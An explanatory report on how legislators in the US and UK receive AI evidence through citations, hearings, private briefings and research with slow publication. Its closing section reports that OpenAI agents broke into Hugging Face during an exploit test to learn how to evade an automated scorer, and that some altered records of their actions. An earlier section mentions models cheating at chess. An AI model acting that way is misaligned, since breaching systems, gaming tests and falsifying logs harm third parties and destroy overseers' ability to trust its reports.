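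Documents from committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from committees under Republican control. To test whether party control caused the difference, Furnas and colleagues followed committees that switched from one party to the other. When a committee switched from Republican to Democratic control, it cited science 196 more times on average over the next two-year term. They found no such change in the terms before a switch, so an existing trend is a less likely explanation. The gap was wider among think tanks, with left-leaning ones more than five times as likely to cite science as right-leaning ones.

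Some of these citations come from witnesses rather than members of Congress, because hearing documents include witnesses' written statements, and professors who testify include references in theirs. The difference between the parties may also reflect the research available, since most US scientists lean Democratic and may study questions that interest Democrats. It may also reflect trust in scientists. In a survey of about 3,500 people who work in or around US politics, 96% of Democrats trusted scientists at least partly to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64% of Republicans. Data for Progress, a progressive think tank, helped fund the study, but the study's data and code are public.

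The best-known result is that the two parties shared only 5 to 6% of the papers they cited. Taken alone, this figure exaggerates the divide, because many papers were cited by only one document and so could not have been shared. Overlap can be low even without partisanship. If each citation were equally likely to come from either party, a paper with two citations would have a 50% chance of being shared, and a paper with five would have a 94% chance.

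Furnas and colleagues allowed for this with a permutation test. They shuffled the party labels at random, keeping fixed the number of citations that each party made and each paper received. By chance, both parties would have cited 12 to 13% of the papers, about twice the actual figure. Among papers with at least two citations, both parties in Congress had cited 31%, compared with 59% expected by chance. For think tanks, the figures were 21% and 51%. The parties do cite different research, but their overlap should be compared with the overlap expected by chance, not with 100%.

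The parties also work on different subjects, which could explain part of the gap. To account for this, Furnas and colleagues paired documents with almost identical titles, and the overlap stayed about as low. In one pair, the left-leaning Urban Institute and the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute both wrote about the minimum wage. The Urban Institute cited research on who gains and loses income, while the Employment Policies Institute cited almost only research on jobs. They cited 62 papers between them, and only one appeared in both documents. Each institute could have quoted its papers accurately and still left out much of the relevant research.

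*Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026) examines the papers that both sides cite. These made up 6.7% of the total, against 14.1% expected by chance. They tended to be older and more highly cited by other scientists, and were less often preprints. Overlap was about half its expected rate in economics, but only 20 to 25% of it in computer science, which contains most technical AI research.

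This is the closest that either study comes to frontier AI, but computer science includes much besides AI, and both datasets end before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Among the papers that only one party's congressional committees cited, less than 2% were preprints, and the average paper was about eight years old when a committee used it. A document about frontier AI that followed this pattern would leave out nearly everything written about current systems. Six of the eight research papers that the California paper cites are preprints, which suggests that staff do not follow the pattern when the subject is AI.

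Furnas and colleagues measured overlap only in scientific papers. If a Democrat and a Republican both relied on the International AI Safety Report and cited nothing else in common, this measure would show no shared evidence. This could matter a good deal for frontier AI, since two government-commissioned reports supplied almost a third of the references in California.

### From briefings into speeches

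Citations in a briefing show what its author used, but not whether any member used the briefing. In a poster at the Metascience 2025 conference, *AI for Evidence-Informed Policymaking*, Mulazadeh (2025) tried to trace members' use of evidence in the UK Parliament. "AI" in the title refers to the method, not the subject of the debates. Mulazadeh collected over 20,000 records from 2022 onwards, including debates, written questions, committee documents and briefings by Parliament's own researchers.

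Mulazadeh used a language model to search the records for places where members had repeated a briefing word for word. She then traced each matching sentence through the briefing's references to its likely original source and sorted the evidence into seven types. She also classified the sentences immediately before and after each match to see how speakers presented the evidence, since a statistic may sound quite different after a sentence about a constituent than after an attack on the government.

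Mulazadeh found that members cited evidence selectively, framed it to suit their purposes and relied strongly on high-impact publications. Some briefings relevant to a debate went unused. The published abstract gives no figures, so readers cannot tell from it whether selective citation is occasional or normal. Verbatim matching also works best for members who read a briefing aloud. Members who understood it well enough to explain it in their own words, arguably a better use of research, would be harder to detect.

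### What a citation count misses

Some of the help legislators receive never appears in a reference. The House of Lords Library wrote its briefing on autonomous AI for a debate that Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened in January 2026. He told the Lords that ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on superintelligence, had helped him prepare his speech (debate record in Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). A month earlier, an MP thanked two people from PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, and urged all MPs to read the briefing it had sent them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Members do not have to disclose such help, and an ordinary count of sources would miss it even when they do.

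Even a careful document can leave important sources out of its footnotes. The longest quotation in the frontier section of the California paper is four paragraphs from Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047. The quotation has no footnote, so it is missing from the table above. It may still have mattered more to legislators than anything else in the paper, because the governor could veto their next bill too.

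A reference also does not show why the author included it. Furnas and colleagues separate three uses of research. In substantive use, the evidence helps someone decide what to do. In strategic use, the person has already decided and cites research to persuade others. In conceptual use, research gradually changes how people understand a problem, often long after they have forgotten where an idea came from. Substantive and strategic use can produce identical footnotes, and conceptual use may produce none. A peer who warned of catastrophe in January 2026 quoted both Amodei and the AI Security Institute (Parallel Parliament, 2026), but the speech does not show whether those sources caused his concern or he looked for them because he was already concerned.

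Citation counts also credit the wrong producer when research is cited through another source. The California staff cite *Time* magazine, not the study itself, for the finding that AI models sometimes cheat when they are losing at chess, and MIT's news office for a method of making chatbots reveal their weaknesses. Both are research findings, but the table records the first as news and the second as "other". According to Westminster Brief, an MP in Parliament cited the House of Commons Library for the figure that data centres use 2.5% of the UK's electricity. Listeners could not tell from that attribution who measured the electricity or how. The Lords Library's briefing on autonomous AI also refers readers to the library's July 2023 briefing for more on other risks, so they have to open that one to find the evidence.

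Universities count citations partly to show that their research has influence. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Bennett School research shapes parliamentary debate on digital sovereignty* (2026) announces that a Commons Library briefing cited work by the school's researchers. The briefing, on how far a state controls the technology it depends on, quotes Aleksei Turobov of the school on the danger of having access to AI systems without the power to audit them. It also links to an article that Tanya Filer, who is affiliated with the school, wrote with Paolo Turrini. These references are good evidence that Library staff found the work and thought it useful, but the announcement gives no example of a member who used it in a debate.

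Finally, a count does not separate sound references from unsound ones. The California staff write that chatbots make up half of all internet activity and cite an article in *Forbes*. Its headline refers to "bots", a much broader term that includes the programs search engines use to index the web. The staff seem to have confused the two, but the table counts the article like any other news source.

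## Whom legislators hear in hearings, inquiries and private briefings

In a hearing or a meeting, legislators can question a source directly, whereas a written briefing gives them evidence that someone else has selected and summarised. But someone still chooses which sources they hear. In the US Congress the two parties choose most witnesses, and in the UK Parliament cross-party committees do. Private meetings often happen because the visitor asked for them.

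### How committees choose and question witnesses

The chair of a congressional committee, who belongs to the majority party, decides whom to invite. The minority party usually names a witness too, often one out of three or four. Under House rules, it can also insist on at least one day of testimony from its own witnesses. The official record sometimes shows which party chose a witness. For one hearing on AI, the House listed Rumman Chowdhury, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, as "Minority Witness". Two of the other witnesses represented technology trade associations.

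Academics may therefore testify because a party expects them to support its case. Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes a House Judiciary hearing on whether federal law should override state laws on AI. Republicans called three witnesses, who all argued that it should. One, Kevin Frazier, came from the University of Texas, so a count of witnesses by employer would include him only as an academic.

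The two parties' witnesses often disagree. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of another House hearing, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued for a moratorium on AI regulation, while Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, warned that the industry had already fooled people once. Thierer was also one of the three Republican witnesses at the Judiciary hearing. Members who hear one witness from each side see the disagreement clearly but, as with paired think tanks in a briefing, cannot tell which view most specialists hold.

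A UK select committee usually begins an inquiry with a call for written evidence, which anyone may answer. Its members then agree on whom to hear in person, with advice from the committee's staff. An academic whom no member has heard of can get an invitation by sending a useful submission. Congress accepts written statements too, but an unknown academic is normally invited to testify only if one of the parties takes an interest.

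Members have little time to test what witnesses tell them. At a joint hearing of both chambers on AI and economic growth, the vice chairman gave each witness five minutes to speak before questions began, according to Tech Policy Press. House members normally get five minutes each for questions, so one long answer can use up a member's whole turn. Witnesses also submit a longer written statement. Members can send further questions after the hearing, and answering in writing gives witnesses time to check the facts, but also to word an evasive reply.

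Some congressional committees put witnesses under oath and others do not, but knowingly lying to Congress can be a crime either way. UK committees can also take sworn evidence but rarely do, and Parliament can treat deliberately misleading evidence as contempt. The threat of punishment discourages witnesses from lying about facts they know, such as whether a company skipped a safety test. It does not make forecasts more accurate, since a witness can sincerely believe one that turns out to be wrong. When facts are disputed, a committee can also compare witnesses' accounts, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee did when it put former employees' evidence to the companies.

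### A House of Lords inquiry

The Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records the first session of a Lords inquiry into large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The committee heard four witnesses together:

- Ian Hogarth, chair of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute
- Jean Innes, incoming chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI
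- Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, who said he was speaking independently
- Ben Brooks, head of public policy at the AI company Stability AI

The chair asked Lawrence to explain what a large language model is, then asked whether any of the others disagreed, a quick way to find out which points specialists dispute. The others added details but did not contradict him.

They differed more when Lord Hall asked what was hype and what was real. Hogarth thought AI was underhyped, and said the computing power used for new models might grow up to a millionfold within a decade. Brooks replied that people focused on ever larger models were overlooking what small firms and independent developers were doing with openly available ones. This view suited Stability AI, which released its own models openly. Lawrence's professorship is named after DeepMind, Google's AI company, yet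 he warned that big technology companies had an interest in keeping their systems closed and might capture regulators.

Lord Hall then asked Hogarth whether such growth would leave fewer companies able to compete. Hogarth found this hard to answer because computing was also getting cheaper. He pointed out that GPT-4 was the only model of its scale when OpenAI trained it, and predicted that there would probably be ten by mid-2024. By following up, Lord Hall got a prediction that the committee could check within a year, rather than only a general claim about growth.

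### Who has testified to Congress

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics, counts the witnesses at congressional hearings on AI. The number rose from 5 in 2017 to 18 in 2022, and then to 131 in 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT. In 2025 it was 102. The table shows where the witnesses came from. Each Congress lasts two years, but the figures for the latest one cover only 2025.

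| Years | Academia | Industry | Government | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018 | 26% | 13% | 35% | 26% |
| 2019–2020 | 35% | 19% | 17% | 30% |
| 2021–2022 | 19% | 28% | 25% | 28% |
| 2023–2024 | 25% | 27% | 15% | 33% |
| 2025 | 15% | 37% | 10% | 38% |

Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group of witnesses, although "other", which includes civil society and non-profit organisations, is slightly larger. The academic share has fallen, but 15% of 102 witnesses is still about 15 academics in one year, three times the number of all witnesses in 2017. The count covers AI in every field, including transport and health care, so it does not show who spoke about frontier risks.

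Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed what witnesses and senators said to each other in the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She classified the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped passages of one to six lines by theme to find beliefs about AI that industry witnesses and senators shared.

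She found three such beliefs: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies are building it in line with American values. In her view, these beliefs came from industry, and senators repeated them without the original caveats. In her best example, Sam Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer and tackle climate change, but could not do so yet. At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, gave curing cancer as an example of AI's "enormously productive uses".

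Some of Leach's other examples are weaker, because the senator spoke first. She quotes William Dally of the chip company Nvidia, who said that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker, who used the same metaphor, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Senator Chris Coons also spoke about AI and democratic values at the first hearing, and the executive Leach quotes on the American approach to regulation spoke four hearings later. Senators and executives may have drawn on ideas that were already common, and Leach traces similar beliefs to debates about the early internet.

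Leach also overstates how far industry dominated the hearings. She writes that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", and in one place that ten of sixteen came from it. But her appendix lists all 21 witnesses, and only eight were from the technology industry alone. Three combined industry with research, and two had left the industry. The rest were four academics, three media representatives and a state official. Leach looked for beliefs that favour industry, so her study cannot show how often senators voiced the opposite. Blumenthal, for example, thought that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away.

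### The Senate's closed forums

While these hearings were under way, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, decided that traditional hearings were not enough. With one other Democrat and two Republicans, he hosted nine private "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023. Fortune (2023) put the total at 165 guests.

The guest list drew complaints before the first forum began. Most of the guests were industry officials, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event*. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that they could lobby Congress with nobody there to challenge them. Axios (2023) reported that more than 70 artists who use generative AI wrote to ask to be heard. Schumer replied that the group was balanced and included labour, civil rights groups and academia.

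Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, collected the guest lists and interviewed attendees. The balance of guests varied a good deal between forums. The national security forum had 21 guests, of whom two came from civil liberties groups, one from a trade union and many more from technology and defence companies. The forum on "doomsday scenarios" was more mixed, with seven of its 17 guests from companies or investment firms, five from think tanks and other non-profit groups, four from universities and one from a union body.

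Schumer opened the doomsday forum by giving everyone thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)", the probability that advanced AI ends in catastrophe. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, said at least 10% but doubted that an exact number was useful. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, compared the risk to other hypothetical ones, such as physicists creating a black hole. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, rejected the question, arguing that the outcome depends on what people decide and should not be treated like a weather forecast.

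Russell told Miller that the guests who put the probability at zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest. If he was right, the senators learned more about the guests' interests than about the risk. But the forum was private, so outsiders cannot check his recollection against a transcript. Some people with a financial interest also do not play down the danger. Dario Amodei, for example, has estimated it at one in four.

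Few senators heard any of this in person. Besides the four hosts, Miller lists only two who attended any of the doomsday forum, though congressional staff also attended.

### The April 2026 roundtable

In April 2026 a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable, a less formal meeting than a hearing, called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". It invited AI executives, academics and companies that use AI. The Associated Press reported an unusually wide range of questions. Members asked about federal workers who put sensitive data into chatbots, AI-generated pornography, the use of AI in the war with Iran, energy use, and whether a military AI system might refuse to take lethal action. One asked how a congressional district could attract AI companies.

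Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, asked the panel whether the AI race might be leading people to engineer their own destruction. Robert Atkinson, the founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, said he did not think AI would kill us, but he urged the government to fund safety research because people need to know much more about how the models work. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a former Pentagon official, was more concerned that the United States would lose its competitive edge if Congress ignored national security. Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, told members that voters expected protection from them, not from companies.

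Atkinson gave Crane an opinion but no way to judge it. Crane could usefully have asked what test result would change Atkinson's mind, since Atkinson had just said that people do not understand the models well. The session covered so many subjects that members had little time for such questions.

### Private briefings

Public sessions are a small part of what members hear. From May 2023 into that summer, almost 50 people spoke at hearings and briefings on AI, while hundreds of meetings took place behind the scenes, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influencers Pound Capitol Hill Hallways to Shape Legislation*. Private contact can also affect a public hearing. Sarah Myers West, who helps lead the AI Now Institute, thought senators were friendly to Altman at his 2023 hearing partly because he had already met lawmakers at a private dinner. This is a critic's interpretation, but members may well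 find it harder to ask hostile questions of a witness they have dined with. West has since testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee on the economic risks of the AI industry (AI Now Institute, 2026).

Companies offer members information that is hard to get elsewhere. In March 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, met privately with members of the House Homeland Security Committee from both parties. They discussed how rivals can copy advanced AI systems and how sensitive technology crosses borders, according to *Anthropic's Clark Briefs Lawmakers Amid Suit* (Thomas, 2026). Anthropic has said that three Chinese companies used its model Claude to improve their own models, and it wants tighter limits on sharing technology. Clark was therefore a source of evidence about the problem while representing a company with a preferred solution, and nobody in such a meeting has the job of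 presenting the other side.

### ControlAI's briefings

The best-documented private briefings on frontier risk come from the campaign group ControlAI. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser there, describes briefing more than 70 UK politicians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about as many were members of the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

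She first shows politicians a one-sentence statement from 2023, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Its signatories include Nobel laureates and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. She relies on their authority because a politician would ask her for proof if she said herself that AI could cause human extinction, and she doubts that a campaigner could prove it convincingly. She then explains that developers understand little of how AI systems work, because they train them on data rather than writing their abilities line by line.

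The briefing also includes ControlAI's polling with YouGov, in which 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove that systems are safe before release. Another argument compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which must meet safety standards before people use them. García Martínez notes that opponents can deny that AI is similar enough. That similarity is the central question, because engineers know what load a bridge must carry, whereas specialists disagree about how dangerous future AI will be.

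García Martínez uses little academic-style research in this pitch. She mentions one preprint, on whether AI models can secretly pursue their own aims, alongside a two-minute video and an article from *The Times*. Politicians can see from the signatures who is worried, but not why, or how many equally qualified people are not worried. Some politicians suspected that technology executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment. García Martínez answers that independent scientists give the same warning, and that some employees gave up valuable shares to speak out.

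She ends by asking politicians to sign a statement that acknowledges the extinction risk and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. One in three of those she met signed. She estimates that 80 to 85% of the politicians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of tools like ChatGPT. MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems, so few offices have anyone with time to study AI. Politicians valued the chance to ask "silly questions" in private, which is hard in a televised hearing.

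By early 2026 García Martínez had given over 140 briefings. She found that a background in computing or an interest in environmental problems affected politicians' reactions more than party did, although she had expected Labour and Conservative politicians to react differently. After one politician interrupted her to ask what they could do about the risk, she began to suggest practical steps earlier in her briefings. By February 2026 more than 100 politicians had signed a statement containing the word "extinction", despite warnings to ControlAI from staff and MPs at the start that nobody would.

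### How ControlAI's supporters measured its success

In an evaluation posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as possible with limited resources, lgonza (2026) and a co-author concluded that ControlAI's campaign was among the fastest and cheapest in recent British political history. They recommended that donors give it more money. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and whose founders include some ControlAI staff. ControlAI was also able to comment on the draft. The evaluators disclosed all this and invited criticism.

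Success here means a signature. ControlAI had 125 signatures by 5 May 2026, 93 of them from Westminster, after more than 160 meetings and with about three staff working on Parliament. The evaluators put the success rate of a meeting at 48.5%, above García Martínez's figure of one in three. The two rates cover different periods, and the higher one excludes politicians who already supported the campaign before meeting ControlAI.

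If each of 160 meetings was with one politician, a rate of 48.5% would produce about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so politicians would then have signed by email or before the briefing began. The total therefore does not show how many people the briefings persuaded.

The evaluators compared ControlAI with eight other campaigns. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate bill, recruited parliamentarians much more slowly, winning the support of 246 in about five and a half years. But ControlAI was not the fastest if only MPs are counted. Its Westminster signatories were split almost equally between the two Houses, so it had won over roughly 46 MPs in sixteen months. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on European Union membership, signed up 87 MPs in about twelve months. That campaign had big advantages, including wide public support and a sympathetic press, whereas hardly any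 politicians had discussed extinction risk when ControlAI began. ControlAI's result is still impressive for a small group working on an unfamiliar subject.

Signatures also do not show what politicians learned. A member may sign because the evidence is convincing, because the famous names are reassuring, or because the request is polite and easy to grant. Nobody tested the politicians' knowledge before and after a briefing, and only an experiment with a comparison group could separate the effect of the briefing from that of the news.

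Actions in Parliament are stronger evidence that some members took the subject seriously. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it, but the Commons had not considered it when the evaluation appeared. By then, ControlAI was also using the same method abroad. In Canada, one staff member had met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and several hearings on superintelligence had followed.

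### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, got more attention from Congress in a few days in September 2026 than years of briefings had. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He resigned from Anthropic after about four months, gave up his shares and announced his decision on X. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their work could wipe out humanity this decade (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). The post received more than 100 million views within days (The News International, 2026, *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress*).

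Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action. Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and invited colleagues to a private briefing. Ro Khanna wanted a new federal agency, and the Republican Anna Paulina Luna proposed a special session of Congress. Amy Klobuchar was working on a bill that would require developers to test models with government experts, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, hoped to make progress on it with her. The News International reported that the post had united three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill.

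Party leaders did much less. Solender found no sign that the Republicans who ran Congress saw the matter as urgent, and the House had only four working days left before the November election. A senior Democrat on one committee, who spoke anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and said extreme predictions usually undermined a person's credibility.

Coxon made two claims that need different evidence. The first was that people inside the companies believe AI could kill everyone. Colleagues quickly supported this in public. *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. Colleagues who speak up are not a representative sample, so an anonymous survey of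 staff would be a better test. The second claim was that the danger is real. An insider's belief is some evidence for this because insiders see models before anyone else, but Coxon's post contained no test result that an outside specialist could check.

According to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times, one policy adviser called it the first time most politicians had actually heard from a researcher. That may be true of most politicians, but Congress had heard similar warnings before. Russell, Yoshua Bengio and William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, all testified at the hearings that Leach studied. Coxon had advantages that they lacked. His post reached the public directly, he had given up money to write it, and it came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and two months before an election.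 Nobody can say how much each advantage contributed.

Some members used the post to support what they already wanted. Ted Lieu had introduced his kill switch bill in July, and he called the post "exhibit number 739" in its favour. Furnas and colleagues call this kind of use strategic. Cruz called the post "highly concerning", but he and the White House adviser David Sacks also shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profit groups that warn about AI. Coxon said the decision was his own. Before he left, he had talked to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now studies AI risk, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*. Kokotajlo told him that leaving was right, but that doesn't amount to organising a campaign.

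New York City Council then held a formal hearing on 5 October. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, invited Coxon while she was promoting a package of AI bills, so his selection served her purposes, much as witnesses in Congress serve the party that calls them. But he did not simply endorse her proposals. He said that a kill switch might help in the short term but would probably not be enough, and called for a slowdown in frontier development, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them, so council members could question Coxon and his former employers on the same day.

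### The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

On 19 November 2026, House members launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a voluntary group for members with a shared interest in the subject. Seven of the 26 founding members are Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). The chairs are the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. Moran had responded to Coxon's post by calling for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking".

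The caucus plans to have AI developers, independent experts and government officials brief members and help them develop solutions. It also wants to help members who do not sit on the relevant committees and would otherwise depend on their own small staffs or on whoever asks to see them. If all three groups come to the same session, members can compare their answers directly, which they could not do in Clark's briefing or ControlAI's.

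A caucus cannot subpoena witnesses, so developers can decline its invitations or send someone who knows little about the tests. The select committee on AI that some Democrats want could have subpoena power, but Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, had not decided in September whether to create one. According to the Hindustan Times report, earlier working groups on AI produced road maps and basic proposals but no federal law governing AI models. The caucus will also have to decide who counts as an independent expert, since many people who know frontier models well have worked for the companies that build them.

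## How quickly each kind of source keeps up with AI

A witness can tell a committee what happened last week, but a document leaves out anything that happened after its research ended. By the time a legislator reads it, developers may have released several stronger models. According to a count by the research group Epoch AI, reported in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the field for about a year. Since a rival overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times, and the median leader has lasted about seven weeks. Evidence doesn't become outdated every seven weeks, because a new leader may be only slightly better than the last, but the figure gives a scale for judging delays.

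### From release to publication

Developers are the quickest source on their own models. They usually publish a system card on the day of release, because their staff have already run the tests. A government institute can be almost as quick if the developer gives it early access, but otherwise it has to wait for the release. When OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, it could already cite the UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. Those tests had shown that such models were getting better at long, multi-step cyber operations.

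Think tanks can respond to an event within days, because they mostly analyse what others have disclosed. University researchers can post a preprint as soon as they finish it, but experiments take time and peer review adds months. *Biomedical and life science articles by female researchers spend longer under review* (Alvarez-Ponce, Batz and Ramirez Torres, 2026) measured the time from submission to acceptance for 7.8 million articles. The medians ranged from 90 to 118 days, depending on the authors' gender. They hardly changed between 2003 and 2024, so there is little reason to expect journals to speed up soon.

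These figures cover only the journal that accepted each paper, and many papers go through one or more rejections first. To account for this, Manganaro (2024), in *The true latency of biomedical research papers*, traced 129,769 manuscripts from the first preprint to the published article. Both studies cover biomedicine. Publication is slower in economics, which legislators need for questions about AI and jobs. The typical wait for acceptance there is about seven months, compared with two in biochemistry, according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2024), a blog about academic publishing.

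AI researchers often publish at conferences, which have fixed deadlines. NeurIPS, one of the largest, accepted submissions for its 2026 meeting until 6 May and notified authors of its decisions on 24 September. The attack on Hugging Face happened in July, two months after the deadline, so papers about it had to go to a different conference, a journal or a preprint server.

Even journals that try to be quick take months. *HKS Misinformation Review*, a Harvard journal, aims to publish articles within one to three months of the start of peer review, but in 2024 it took about five months from submission, according to its *About our Numbers*. Systematic reviews, which combine all the studies on a question, take longest. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* cites an average of 67.3 weeks between registering the plan and publishing the result. The table compares these waits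 with the seven-week median and adds figures for a biology journal, *Proceedings B*, from the Royal Society's *Publishing times*.

| Route | Period measured | Days | Changes of lead, at one every seven weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Deadline to decision | 141 | 3 |
| HKS Misinformation Review, 2024 | Submission to publication | 156 | 3 |
| Biomedical papers (Manganaro) | First preprint to journal publication | 199 | 4 |
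| *Proceedings B* (Royal Society) | Submission to online publication | 217 | 4 |
| Systematic reviews | Registration to publication | 471 | 10 |

Official summaries of research add further delay. POST takes three to six months to produce each major briefing, and the International AI Safety Report comes out about once a year. Some parliamentary staff have complained, with good reason, that academic work arrives too late.

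### Old models in new papers

A paper can also be out of date because its authors tested an old model. The preprint *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) covers 11,628 publications on language models in medicine. For the half that named a model in the title or abstract, it measures the time from the release of the newest model named to the study's publication. The average grew from about four months in early 2023 to eighteen in mid-2026. The median was 21 months for randomised trials and three for preprints.

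Bin Tareaf and colleagues blame the choice of model more than slow research. They found that 62% of randomised trials had tested a family of models that its developer no longer updated, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families that developers still updated, trials were no further behind than preprints, but this comparison includes only 22 trials. A model may also have been current when a trial began and obsolete when the results came out, in which case slow research is still to blame. Either way, they are right that researchers should design trials so that they can swap in a newer model.

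*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) removed the effect of publishing delay by comparing the model each paper tested with the best one available at the time of the test, across 12,668 papers from medicine, law, coding, education and science. The median paper's model trailed the best one by about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, two Anthropic models a full version apart, and this gap grew over time. However, most papers did not state when they ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually had to estimate the date. Among the 746 papers that did give a date, the gap was only a third as large. It is therefore fairly certain that academics tend to test models weaker than the best available, but much less certain how much weaker.

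This makes papers hard for parliamentary staff to use. Only 18% of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full gave the date of testing, and about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A researcher who reads in an abstract that AI fails at medical diagnosis may not know that the study tested a cheap model from two years earlier. Trials were the worst at reporting the model version, and half of those in the medical collection gave too little detail to identify it. Gringras and Salahshoor point out that an old result may still hold for new models, but someone has to repeat the test to find out.

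### The attack on Hugging Face

Evidence about an incident can reach legislators much faster. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the main part of the attack by OpenAI's agents began on 8 July 2026 and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion, but the company was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data. On 19 July the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, published *Hugging Face's Autonomous AI Agent Breach* (2026), its guidance for other organisations, before anyone had announced whose agents they were.

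OpenAI did not know either. Forlini reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July led the company to evidence the next day that its own agents were responsible. It published what it called preliminary findings on 21 July.

OpenAI soon had to add to its first statement, which named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model". A week later it explained that the second model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identified this prototype as the main driver of the attack. Between the first two statements, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill excludes models that developers use only internally, so it would apparently not cover the prototype, but nobody could have known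 this from OpenAI's first statement.

The explanation of why the agents broke into Hugging Face changed too. They were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI can exploit security flaws. OpenAI wrote in July that they had done so to obtain the test's solutions, and on 29 July Fortune (2026) reported that the agents might not even have considered this cheating. But when two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, read the agents' records, they found that the agents could already produce answers without solving the problems properly. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to stop the automated scorer from noticing this. Forlini reports that some agents also altered the records of what they had done. A legislator who believed the July account might have concluded that companies should keep test answers somewhere safer. The August account gives more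 reason to worry about whether companies can trust their own logs.

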